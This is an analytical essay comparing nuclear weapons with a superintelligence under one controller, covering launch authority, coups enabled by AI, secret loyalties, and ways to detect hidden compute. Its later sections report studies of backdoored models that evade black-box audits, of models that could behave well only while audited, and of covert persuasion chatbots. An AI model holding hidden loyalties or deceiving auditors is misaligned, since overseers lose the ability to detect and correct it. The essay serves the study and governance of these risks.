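Truman seems to have been genuinely horrified by the atomic bombings, but his government then occupied Japan for more than six years, and American officials drafted its constitution. A president could therefore recoil from the bomb and still be comfortable remaking another country. Many historians consider the occupation a success, and Japan has kept the constitution ever since, but these good results make it harder to say where such a president should stop.

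A good purpose can also justify one power after another. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that America and its allies must lead in superintelligence and use their lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else, so that nobody builds terrible new weapons. The aim is reasonable, but enforcing the norms requires knowing what is happening in every country's laboratories and being able to stop governments that refuse to comply. If some keep trying, the next step is to replace them. At each stage, stopping would seem to put everything achieved so far at risk. In the same way, a president who would have been shocked by a proposal to run the upstream country might accept the last step in the table after taking the first five.

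Aschenbrenner doesn't want America to rule the world, and he thinks anyone with a superintelligence would find it hard to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". He values freedom because he doesn't know what the right values are. This humility is attractive, but it might not last through years of excellent advice. A controller whose system had been right about medicine, economics and war would have some grounds for thinking it was also right about how other people should live.

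A refusal to kill is still some evidence of character. Someone who refuses to kill millions is probably more decent than average in other ways, and may respect other people's right to govern themselves. A benevolent ruler might do a lot of good, especially if wealth became so plentiful that generosity required little sacrifice. But we can't learn from the nuclear record which leaders would refuse to rule people even when they believed it was for those people's own good, because no leader could use a bomb to govern another country well.

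### Why a general-purpose technology might spread

AI's breadth also underlies an argument against worrying about a sole controller. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that the most important use of nuclear fission in world politics is the bomb, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They expect AI to be used mostly in business and in military work that involves no weapons. They also describe the strategic value of nuclear weapons as binary, because even a crude old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI, like that of engines or aircraft carriers, rises gradually with its performance.

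Patel's March essay compares AI to industrialisation rather than to nuclear weapons, on the grounds that a nuclear bomb "does one thing" while AI has thousands of uses. Industrialisation also produced horrifying weapons, including the nuclear bomb, but free societies restricted those weapons without giving governments control of every factory.

General-purpose technologies usually take decades to spread, and they end up in many hands. Electricity, for example, did not let any one owner conquer the world. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), describes how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Horowitz and Kahn add that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many into China, and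 anyone can copy an algorithm. Organisations can also be slow to adopt what is available. *AI and International Security*, by Laird (2026), quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the American navy, who compares this to offering a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

If AI does spread like this, the upstream government in the dam dispute would have a powerful system of its own to check the treaty, answer the arguments and protect the gates. Patel acknowledges that his position depends on this. He expects many competing companies, but agrees that if a single organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers that nobody could match, it should not be a private company.

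Superintelligence might not follow the usual pattern. Electricity spread because its owners made money by selling it and others had time to copy the equipment. A sole controller of superintelligence might keep the best system private, and the system could do much of the work of putting itself to use. Progress may also be much faster. In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Ownership of the necessary computers is also fairly concentrated. Dylan Patel (no relation), who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

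Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be binary after all, by giving its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Having thousands of uses does not prevent a technology from having a single owner.

### Superintelligence as a decisive weapon

Some people think this emphasis on peaceful uses misses the main danger. Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon humanity will ever have developed. His historical model is the 1991 Gulf War, when he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

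Aschenbrenner expects a superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could be decisive. Better sensors could find now almost undetectable submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles in their silos, and robot-run factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The winner might suffer hardly any casualties. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports an even more urgent warning from Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who sees a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

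These forecasts may be wrong about the timing, and nobody has shown that drones could find every submarine. Even if the forecasts are right, they don't make superintelligence much more like a nuclear weapon. A nuclear attack invites retaliation and leaves ruins, while the attack Aschenbrenner describes would prevent retaliation and leave cities intact. Thompson suggests that the nuclear comparison holds for the parts of AI that resemble nuclear weapons. That is sensible for regulators who can deal with the parts separately, but a sole controller would have all of them at once.

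Military victory alone doesn't give the winner control. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years after losing the Gulf War. Whoever used the superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes to win a war could also govern with it afterwards, because it could supply robot police, watch the population and detect disloyalty.

A weapon like this might also work without anyone firing it. If the upstream government knew that its neighbour could disarm it in an afternoon, it might release the water before anyone asked. The president could then truthfully claim never to have used the system against another country.

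## How far each instrument depends on other people's cooperation

A president who set out today to take over the upstream country would need thousands of helpers, including diplomats to draft the treaty, campaigners to win support for it, hackers to get into the dam's controls, and people to keep hostile politicians out of office. Any of them could refuse, work slowly or call a journalist. An obedient superintelligence could do all of their jobs, so the president would need hardly anyone's consent.

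A nuclear arsenal gives a ruler much less independence from other people than an obedient superintelligence would. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and a modern arsenal still needs engineers, maintenance workers, missile and submarine crews, and taxpayers to fund it. Nuclear weapons also can't do the everyday work of holding power, so the ruler needs as many soldiers, police and officials as before.

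The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how little a nuclear arsenal helps without other people's cooperation. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and took his nuclear briefcase, which left them in charge of the largest nuclear arsenal in the world. But they also needed to capture the parliament building in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm it. The coup collapsed after three days, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year with tens of thousands of warheads still in its arsenal.

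### How an American launch order travels

Neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule an American president who orders a nuclear strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). The president can't launch a missile personally, though. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, traces the order through the people who have to carry it out:

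1. The president contacts a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, and chooses a strike from a book of prepared plans or asks for a new one. Military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared plans.
2. Officers at the command centre check the president's identity and turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which includes the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. They can send it within a minute.
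3. Launch crews receive the message in seconds and compare its codes with codes from a locked safe.
4. On land, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough. On a submarine, four people have to take part.

Land-based missiles can fly two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

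The crews at the end of this chain are a weak check, because the missiles would still launch if three of the five crews refused. The officers also don't know why the president gave the order. They are legally required to disobey an illegal order, but they normally presume that an order from the proper source is legal, and disobeying a legal order in wartime can carry the death penalty.

Senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, have a better chance to object. If no attack is under way, they have time to ask questions and bring in other advisers. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he couldn't imagine these officers simply carrying out an illegal order, but conceded it was theoretically possible. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a modified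 order more often than to a refusal. If missiles seem to be on their way, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide, which leaves little time for anyone to object.

In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried by President Nixon's erratic behaviour that he told military officials to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear launch order. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, told commanders to call him if such an order came. Knight-Boyle points out that officers would have had no duty to follow either instruction. Neither president gave a launch order, so nobody knows whether the instructions would have worked. Still, a president who expects awkward questions and leaks has some reason not to give the order.

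Human hesitation also protects against mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he wasn't certain. An obedient superintelligence could probably guard against such mistakes at least as well, because no leader intends to start a war over a faulty satellite reading. But it would not protect anyone from a leader who knowingly ordered an attack.

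### Whom a ruler has to pay

Rulers depend on supporters even when nobody is refusing an order. The best-known account of this is selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader can't do without. That coalition may be close to half the voters in a democracy or a few dozen generals in a military dictatorship. To stay in power, a leader has to give it at least as much as a challenger could credibly promise.

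The leader can pay supporters with private rewards, such as cash and well-paid jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads and honest courts. A leader with $1 billion to spend could give each member of a 1,000-person coalition $1 million, which is worth more to them than any road. If the coalition had 10 million members, each would get only $100, so a good hospital or a new road would be likely to buy more support. Leaders with large coalitions therefore tend to govern better, even if they are no kinder than other leaders.

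The size of the coalition also affects its loyalty. A supporter who helps a challenger take power may not get a place in the new coalition. If the challenger could pick anyone from the selectorate, the supporter's chance of getting a place would be roughly W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. With 1,000 places and a selectorate of a million, the chance is 0.1%, so supporters have good reason to stay loyal, even for modest rewards. If W is half of S, the chance is 50%, and the leader has to offer more to keep them.

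The political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the theory's main statistical results don't hold up once researchers control properly for democracy. But hardly anyone disputes the more modest claim that matters here, which is that rulers need some people's help and have to keep those people reasonably content.

If AI could do the work of soldiers, administrators and researchers, W, the size of the ruler's winning coalition, could shrink towards zero. The theory implies that such a ruler would have no supporters to reward, but no ruler has ever been in that position, so this goes well beyond the theory's evidence. Even a dictator with a tiny coalition usually wants a fairly healthy and educated workforce, because workers produce the wealth that pays the generals, and AI workers would weaken that motive too.

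Ordinary people would then receive only what the ruler wanted to give them. This might be a great deal, since selectorate theory allows for leaders who spend their surplus on public projects they care about, and a sole controller's surplus could be enormous. But people could not compel the ruler to provide it, because they could not withhold anything the ruler needed.

### Three ways to do without followers

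In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how someone might reach that position. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army didn't intervene, but even that required many people to agree. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. If AI becomes as computationally efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

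Forethought identifies three ways in which such systems could replace human followers:

- **Singular loyalty.** A leader openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey him or her. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody makes clear which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.
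- **Secret loyalties.** AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive might order a company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, until the army bought robots that obeyed the executive. Auditors with weaker technology might never notice.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack the army's robots, build a drone force in secret or plan a political takeover.

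The three can reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could hide a loyalty that nobody else could find. After a successful coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped. A dictator who relies on human troops can't safely do this, because somebody still has to command them.

Before the robots are in place, the plan still depends on people to approve, build and install them, and those people can refuse. Robots that fully replace soldiers may also take longer to arrive than software that replaces analysts. This gives society a real chance to stop a coup, but the chance may be hard to recognize because each step can have an ordinary justification. In another of the report's scenarios, engineers at an AI company want the systems that will replace them to follow ethical constraints as well as the law, but managers,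 who need not be plotting a coup, reject the idea because it would reduce productivity.

Forethought proposes a long list of safeguards. The main ones are:

| Danger | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Train AI systems to follow the law; require several officials to approve large military orders; let no one person command enough military AI for a coup |
| Secret loyalties | Have independent auditors examine the models, training data and code; buy military AI from several suppliers; fit autonomous weapons with off-switches that people control |
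| Exclusive access | Share powerful systems with employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties; log how people use them and review the logs |

Many of these safeguards restore human roles that automation would remove. If large groups of robots take orders only through human officers, a would-be dictator needs those officers, and they can refuse. The report also suggests, more tentatively, forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. These rules add delay and expense, and a government at war might resent them.

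The report accepts that a powerful leader could abolish many of the safeguards, but argues that some are hard for one person to remove, such as terms in a contract with an outside company. It also argues that many leaders are opportunists who would seize power only if they had an easy chance. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier condition for a first strike, in which a lower chance of success makes an attack less attractive to any leader. But the safeguards offer little protection once someone already has sole control, because the other people who were supposed to share power no longer have a comparable system.

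### Building an AI that refuses

Perhaps the system itself could replace the reluctant subordinate as a check on unlawful orders. If a president ordered a superintelligence to arrest the leader of the opposition without charge, a system trained to follow the law would refuse, and so would every copy of it in the army and the police. It might refuse more reliably than human officers, who have careers to protect and families to worry about.

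One objection is that such a system is no longer fully obedient, because if the president wants the arrest and the system refuses, it has put the law above the president's wishes. Boaz Barak's definition reduces this conflict, because his obedient machine follows principles and regulations as well as instructions. But somebody still has to decide what the regulations mean when they conflict with an order.

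Forethought considers three ways of settling unclear cases and finds a danger in each:

- The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. Those authors would then have great power, especially if their intentions were not apparent to anyone else.
- It could defer to a committee, such as a supreme court. The committee could then stage a coup of its own. A human army would probably ignore judges who declared themselves the government, but a perfectly deferential one would not.
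- It could judge for itself what a reasonable reading would be. It might then accept a loophole that no legislator had foreseen.

The report doesn't choose between them. It recommends testing models on a huge range of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

The objection is right about the word "obedient", but that doesn't make the design bad. A system that refuses some orders is still far from being a sovereign superintelligence. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd hasn't taken over the country, and the people in charge can still choose any lawful course of action. The comparison is limited, however, because a single soldier's refusal keeps only one rifle from firing, while a system whose copies filled every military and government post could stop the whole government at once by refusing.

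Refusals also don't support the argument that nuclear restraint shows we can trust the humans who give the orders. Someone who feels safe because the system would refuse a terrible order is trusting the system, or the people who trained it.

An AI's refusals also have practical weaknesses. A controller who dominates the legislature can change the law, and many of the steps that would take the president from a water treaty to control of the upstream country might be legal anyway. AI systems can act on false information, like a missile crew that can't tell why an order has arrived, though a superintelligence would presumably be harder to fool. The most serious weakness is that whoever controls the training can remove the refusals, whereas a president may be able to dismiss a stubborn general but can't change the general's conscience.

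### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 concerned an AI developer's attempt to limit a government's use of its product. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military customers had always banned using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

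In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's leaders. He called their concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger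 to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The company challenged the decisions in two courts, which disagreed:

- On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
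- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quote the majority's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, when Morse thought the full court would probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

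The government has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces uncertain about a tool they depend on. Voters can also remove a president but have no say over who runs an AI company. If the company's software were doing the work of an army, its chief executive's veto would also be a worrying concentration of power. But a promise to stay within the law is a weak safeguard where the law has not caught up with the technology.

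The dispute was over a contract, and Claude itself did not refuse the Pentagon's orders. Hegseth still treated two narrow restrictions as an unacceptable veto. A government that reacts this way to a contract clause would probably object at least as strongly to a superintelligence that could refuse its orders, and press for an obedient one.

Even a complete victory in court would give Anthropic little control over what the Pentagon does. The California ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from any company, so a developer's refusal stops the government only if every other capable developer refuses too. If only one company had a superintelligence, it would have far more bargaining power because the government could not go to a competitor. The government would also have a much stronger reason to take control of the system through the law. Whichever of them won could become the system's sole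 controller.

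## What outsiders can see of each

Governments can deter only what they can detect and attribute, and the public can condemn a leader only for acts it knows about and can trace to that leader. If the gates of the upstream dam opened one night during a drought, the upstream government would first have to work out whether a machine had failed or somebody had broken in, and if somebody had, who it was. Until it knew, it would have nobody to threaten or punish.

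The earlier condition for a first strike also covers secret acts if p now stands for the chance that the victim never identifies the culprit. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000 from retaliation, the act is worthwhile only if p exceeds 99%. A leader who launches a nuclear missile has almost no chance of going unidentified, because satellites detect the launch. But suppose the victim would notice only one break-in out of ten, and could prove who was behind one in twenty of those it noticed. The chance of getting caught is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, so p is 99.5% and the break-in is worthwhile, even though the victim could retaliate as severely as before.

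### How nuclear activity shows itself

Making, basing and testing nuclear weapons all leave physical traces.

| Activity | Trace | How outsiders find it |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | Industrial plants, specialised imports, stray uranium particles | Satellite images, trade records, inspectors' swabs |
| Extracting plutonium from reactor fuel | Radioactive krypton gas | Air samples |
| Basing missiles on land | Rows of silos, with roads and fences | Satellite images |
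| Testing underground | Seismic waves | Seismometers |
| Testing in the open air | A double flash and radioactive dust | Satellites and air samples |

In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. Seismologists in many countries recorded all six of North Korea's underground tests. Nuclear powers also have a reason to let others know what they have, since an arsenal can deter only those who know about it. They publicize their submarines, for example, while keeping the positions secret.

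The United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive dust from it. On 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion, a weather plane carrying filters for such dust flew from Japan to Alaska. One filter paper gave a reading of 85 counts a minute, according to Northrup and Rock's insider account in the CIA's internal journal. The air force had recently lowered its alarm threshold from 100 counts to 50, so the reading set off an alert. It was the 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111 (Burr 2009).

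American officials detected radioactive debris before they could identify its source. On 9 September the head of the CIA could tell President Truman in a memorandum only about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. Meanwhile, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The navy found more debris in rainwater. Chemists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the American bomb, judged that the material came from nuclear fission and was probably no more than a month old. By 22 September the air force was confident that a plutonium bomb had exploded over Asia between 26 and 29 August.

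Truman told the public about the Soviet test the next day. Some officials had wanted to wait for more analysis, but a rumour was about to reach the press. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned Soviet leaders, who did not know that the Americans could detect a test. They had hoped secrecy would keep the United States from speeding up its own weapons programme. Instead, the news helped persuade American officials to call for a huge increase in military spending.

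The Americans nearly missed it. The monitoring network had been operating routinely only since that spring, and during the alert a defence research board ordered a halt to spending on it. The air force had to persuade the board's chairman to withdraw the order.

The Americans had also missed almost everything that led up to the Soviet test in 1949. Three days before Truman announced it, CIA analysts still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The agency's agents had obtained details of a plant in Soviet-occupied Germany that made calcium for extracting uranium metal from ore, but the analysts did not take this information into account.

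A government can hide a nuclear weapons programme for much longer if it doesn't test the weapons. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s without discovering a large secret enrichment programme, which was revealed only after the Gulf War. South Africa built six bombs. Other governments had suspected the programme since the 1970s, but the world learned the details in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had already dismantled the bombs.

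Even a nuclear explosion can be hard for outsiders to identify. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear test, over the ocean far south of Africa. Many experts suspect Israel tested a weapon, but a White House panel thought the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, and no government ever faced punishment.

These are failures to detect preparations or a remote test. The whole world would find out if someone dropped a nuclear bomb on a city, and the nuclear taboo depends on that. With a superintelligence, outsiders might instead notice it being built but not notice it being used.

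### Whether a superintelligence exists

Outsiders would want to know whether anyone has a superintelligence, whom it serves and what it is doing. Whether anyone has one is probably the easiest to find out, at least while advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips usually used as a yardstick, need about 130 megawatts of power, as much as a small city uses.

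*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to find data centres, concludes that satellites can reliably spot those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. One image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Sales and company records also help. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

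That leaves 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. They therefore can't rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger one would be hard to conceal.

A government can search its own territory much more closely. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about as much electricity as 20 American homes. They use it around the clock, whereas most businesses use far less at night. In one set of measurements, only six of 796 buildings with a high average load had demand nearly as steady.

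Electricity companies already do this kind of detection. In British Columbia, hidden cannabis farms were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and a typical site used roughly as much power as Parshall's 16 chips. The utility compared the power flowing into each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. When searching for chips, inspectors would have to visit sites where such data was inconclusive. Parshall expects this to require around 30,000 inspections a year in many scenarios, about as many as American workplace-safety officials carry out now.

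Foreign governments can't read a rival's electricity meters, so they would depend more on satellites and people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests looking at suppliers' records, news reports and social media, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Scher and Thiergart add spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks. The Manhattan Project leaked badly despite its strict security, and Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project a year or two. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that an AI project with equally strict security would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, so rivals would stay close behind.

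Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that American AI projects are secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. Strategists who hope the threat of sabotage will deter a rush to build superintelligence depend on rivals noticing a project in time to sabotage it. But Delaney thinks China might follow the research accurately and still misjudge what it would lead to, much as CIA analysts misjudged the Soviet bomb.

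All these methods find computers, suppliers or staff, and only the staff are likely to know how capable the software is. From orbit, a data centre running a superintelligence looks the same as one running a homework assistant. A company that built a superintelligence would leave no trace like the one on the Alaskan filter paper. Its staff might realise what they had during routine testing, and outsiders would learn of it when someone talked or when the effects became too large to miss.

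A superintelligence could make these traces fainter. It could do the work of researchers who might otherwise talk, and find more efficient algorithms so that a copy needed fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that algorithmic progress is already reducing the computing power that dangerous capabilities require. As that requirement falls, finding hidden facilities is the first part of verification that stops being workable.

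The first superintelligence would probably first run in a huge data centre that outsiders already knew about. The best defence against a hidden one is to start monitoring before it exists. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research institute RAND has urged the American government to do roughly this, by getting a clearer view of computing at home and abroad and developing technology to verify agreements.

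### Whom it serves

Everyone might know that a superintelligence exists and still be wrong about whom it obeys. Some of Forethought's coup scenarios depend on such a secret loyalty. The main evidence of one is in the system's behaviour and its training data.

People tend to notice clumsy favouritism quickly. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. Two recent experiments suggest that a more selective loyalty is much harder to find.

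Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician. The models were meant to do this only with users who already held extreme views, and otherwise to behave like normal assistants. They showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations under the intended circumstances, and in at most 1% when the conversation involved a different politician.

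Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could discover the loyalty from the outside, by questioning the models and prompting them in other ways. The results depended on what the auditors knew:

- Auditors who knew only that there might be a secret loyalty found it 0% of the time.
- Auditors who also knew the circumstances that triggered it still found it 0% of the time.
- Auditors who knew the politician's name did better, but their most successful technique worked only 17% of the time.

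Inspecting the training data worked much better. Another AI model could pick out the harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it also raised more false alarms.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country, and trained the models not to admit to it. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time when the investigator could only chat with the model, and 58% of the time when it also had the best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped less, and sometimes lowered the investigator's success rate.

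The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But the models with secrets were far less capable than a superintelligence, which might recognise an audit and behave perfectly until it was over. It is unclear whether investigators or the models they examine would gain more as AI improves. For now, outsiders who can only talk to a model should take little reassurance from finding nothing.

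Inspectors with access to the training data have a better chance of detecting a model's loyalties, but someone has to grant that access, and the inspectors have to want to look. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that every American institution now able to evaluate leading models belongs to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to search for loyalty to a foreign power or an AI company, but much less reason to search for loyalty to the president.

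A sole controller might not need a secret loyalty. The system could openly obey whoever held a certain office or password, and the public might still not know who was giving the orders or what they were. Even if the system gave the faithful account of its actions that Boaz Barak requires, the controller could order it to give that account to nobody else.

### What it is used for

Inspectors can learn something about what a data centre is doing without reading its files. Training a model and running a finished one use electricity in different patterns, and Parshall cites work that distinguishes the two from readings at a facility's meter. The eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include cameras, resident inspectors, network traffic measurements, and repeating a declared computation to check its result. These methods could show that a facility had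 not trained a forbidden model. It would be much harder to tell whether a permitted model was designing drought-resistant crops or planning how to keep a neighbour's opposition party out of office, because the chips would be doing much the same thing.

Outsiders would often have to infer how a superintelligence was being used from its effects. Covert persuasion has been one of the most feared uses, because a company that controls a popular chatbot could quietly tilt what millions of people read. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' own chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject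 could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale did pick up a slight shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The covert version had few chances to work:

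- It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.
- Four in ten people never encountered it, although the researchers had chosen a topic that fits easily into talk about jobs and money, and had added features partway through to encourage such talk.
- People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that independent auditors could catch a company running such a chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions and watching for political drift in the answers.

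This is good evidence against easy concealment, and part of it should apply to much more capable systems. A superintelligence might argue better, but that would not make people bring up politics while planning a holiday. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbot beat elite debaters in conversations about a policy that both sides had agreed to discuss.

But the study covered one topic, with a deliberately restrained chatbot and participants who knew they were in an experiment. It also measured only one route to power. A controller whose covert messages had failed could fund an open campaign with excellent arguments, and voters would see the arguments but might not know who was behind them.

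Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion has worked outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can now get the technology. If successes were common among so many possible users, at least a few should have become public. The argument is weaker for a single, very careful user, because a completely successful covert campaign would not appear in the evidence.

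Other uses would leave even less for outsiders to find. A president could ask the system how to divide a rival party, which generals to promote or what to offer a foreign minister, and then act on the advice in person. Observers would see a politician with unusually good judgement. When the system acted directly, as in the break-in at the dam, it might hide its role well enough that the victim blamed a faulty valve.

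Rivals would find it hard to say when a country developing AI had gone too far. Delaney notes that a nuclear strike is a discrete event, while AI development has no definite point at which another country would know that it had to respond. A vague limit can still deter, at least when the other side can see what it is responding to. NATO can see Russian aircraft on radar, and Russia can't be sure what one would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. Delaney thinks this uncertainty makes Russia more cautious.

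## Whether one controller could be left without a rival

Rivals may be only months behind whoever builds the first superintelligence, and some of them will have nuclear weapons. A rival could hold the controller back with a similar system or with enough surviving missiles. To have nothing to fear, the controller would need a lasting lead large enough to overcome both.

### How a lead could grow

AI companies now use AI to do part of the research that improves AI. Each better system can do more of that research, so the next one arrives sooner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

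The leader gets the speed-up first, which widens its lead. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and each does research ten times faster once its AI can do it unaided. In the six months before B reaches that point, A makes five years of progress at the old pace. The two then move at the same speed, and B is still six months behind, but A is now ahead by that much progress.

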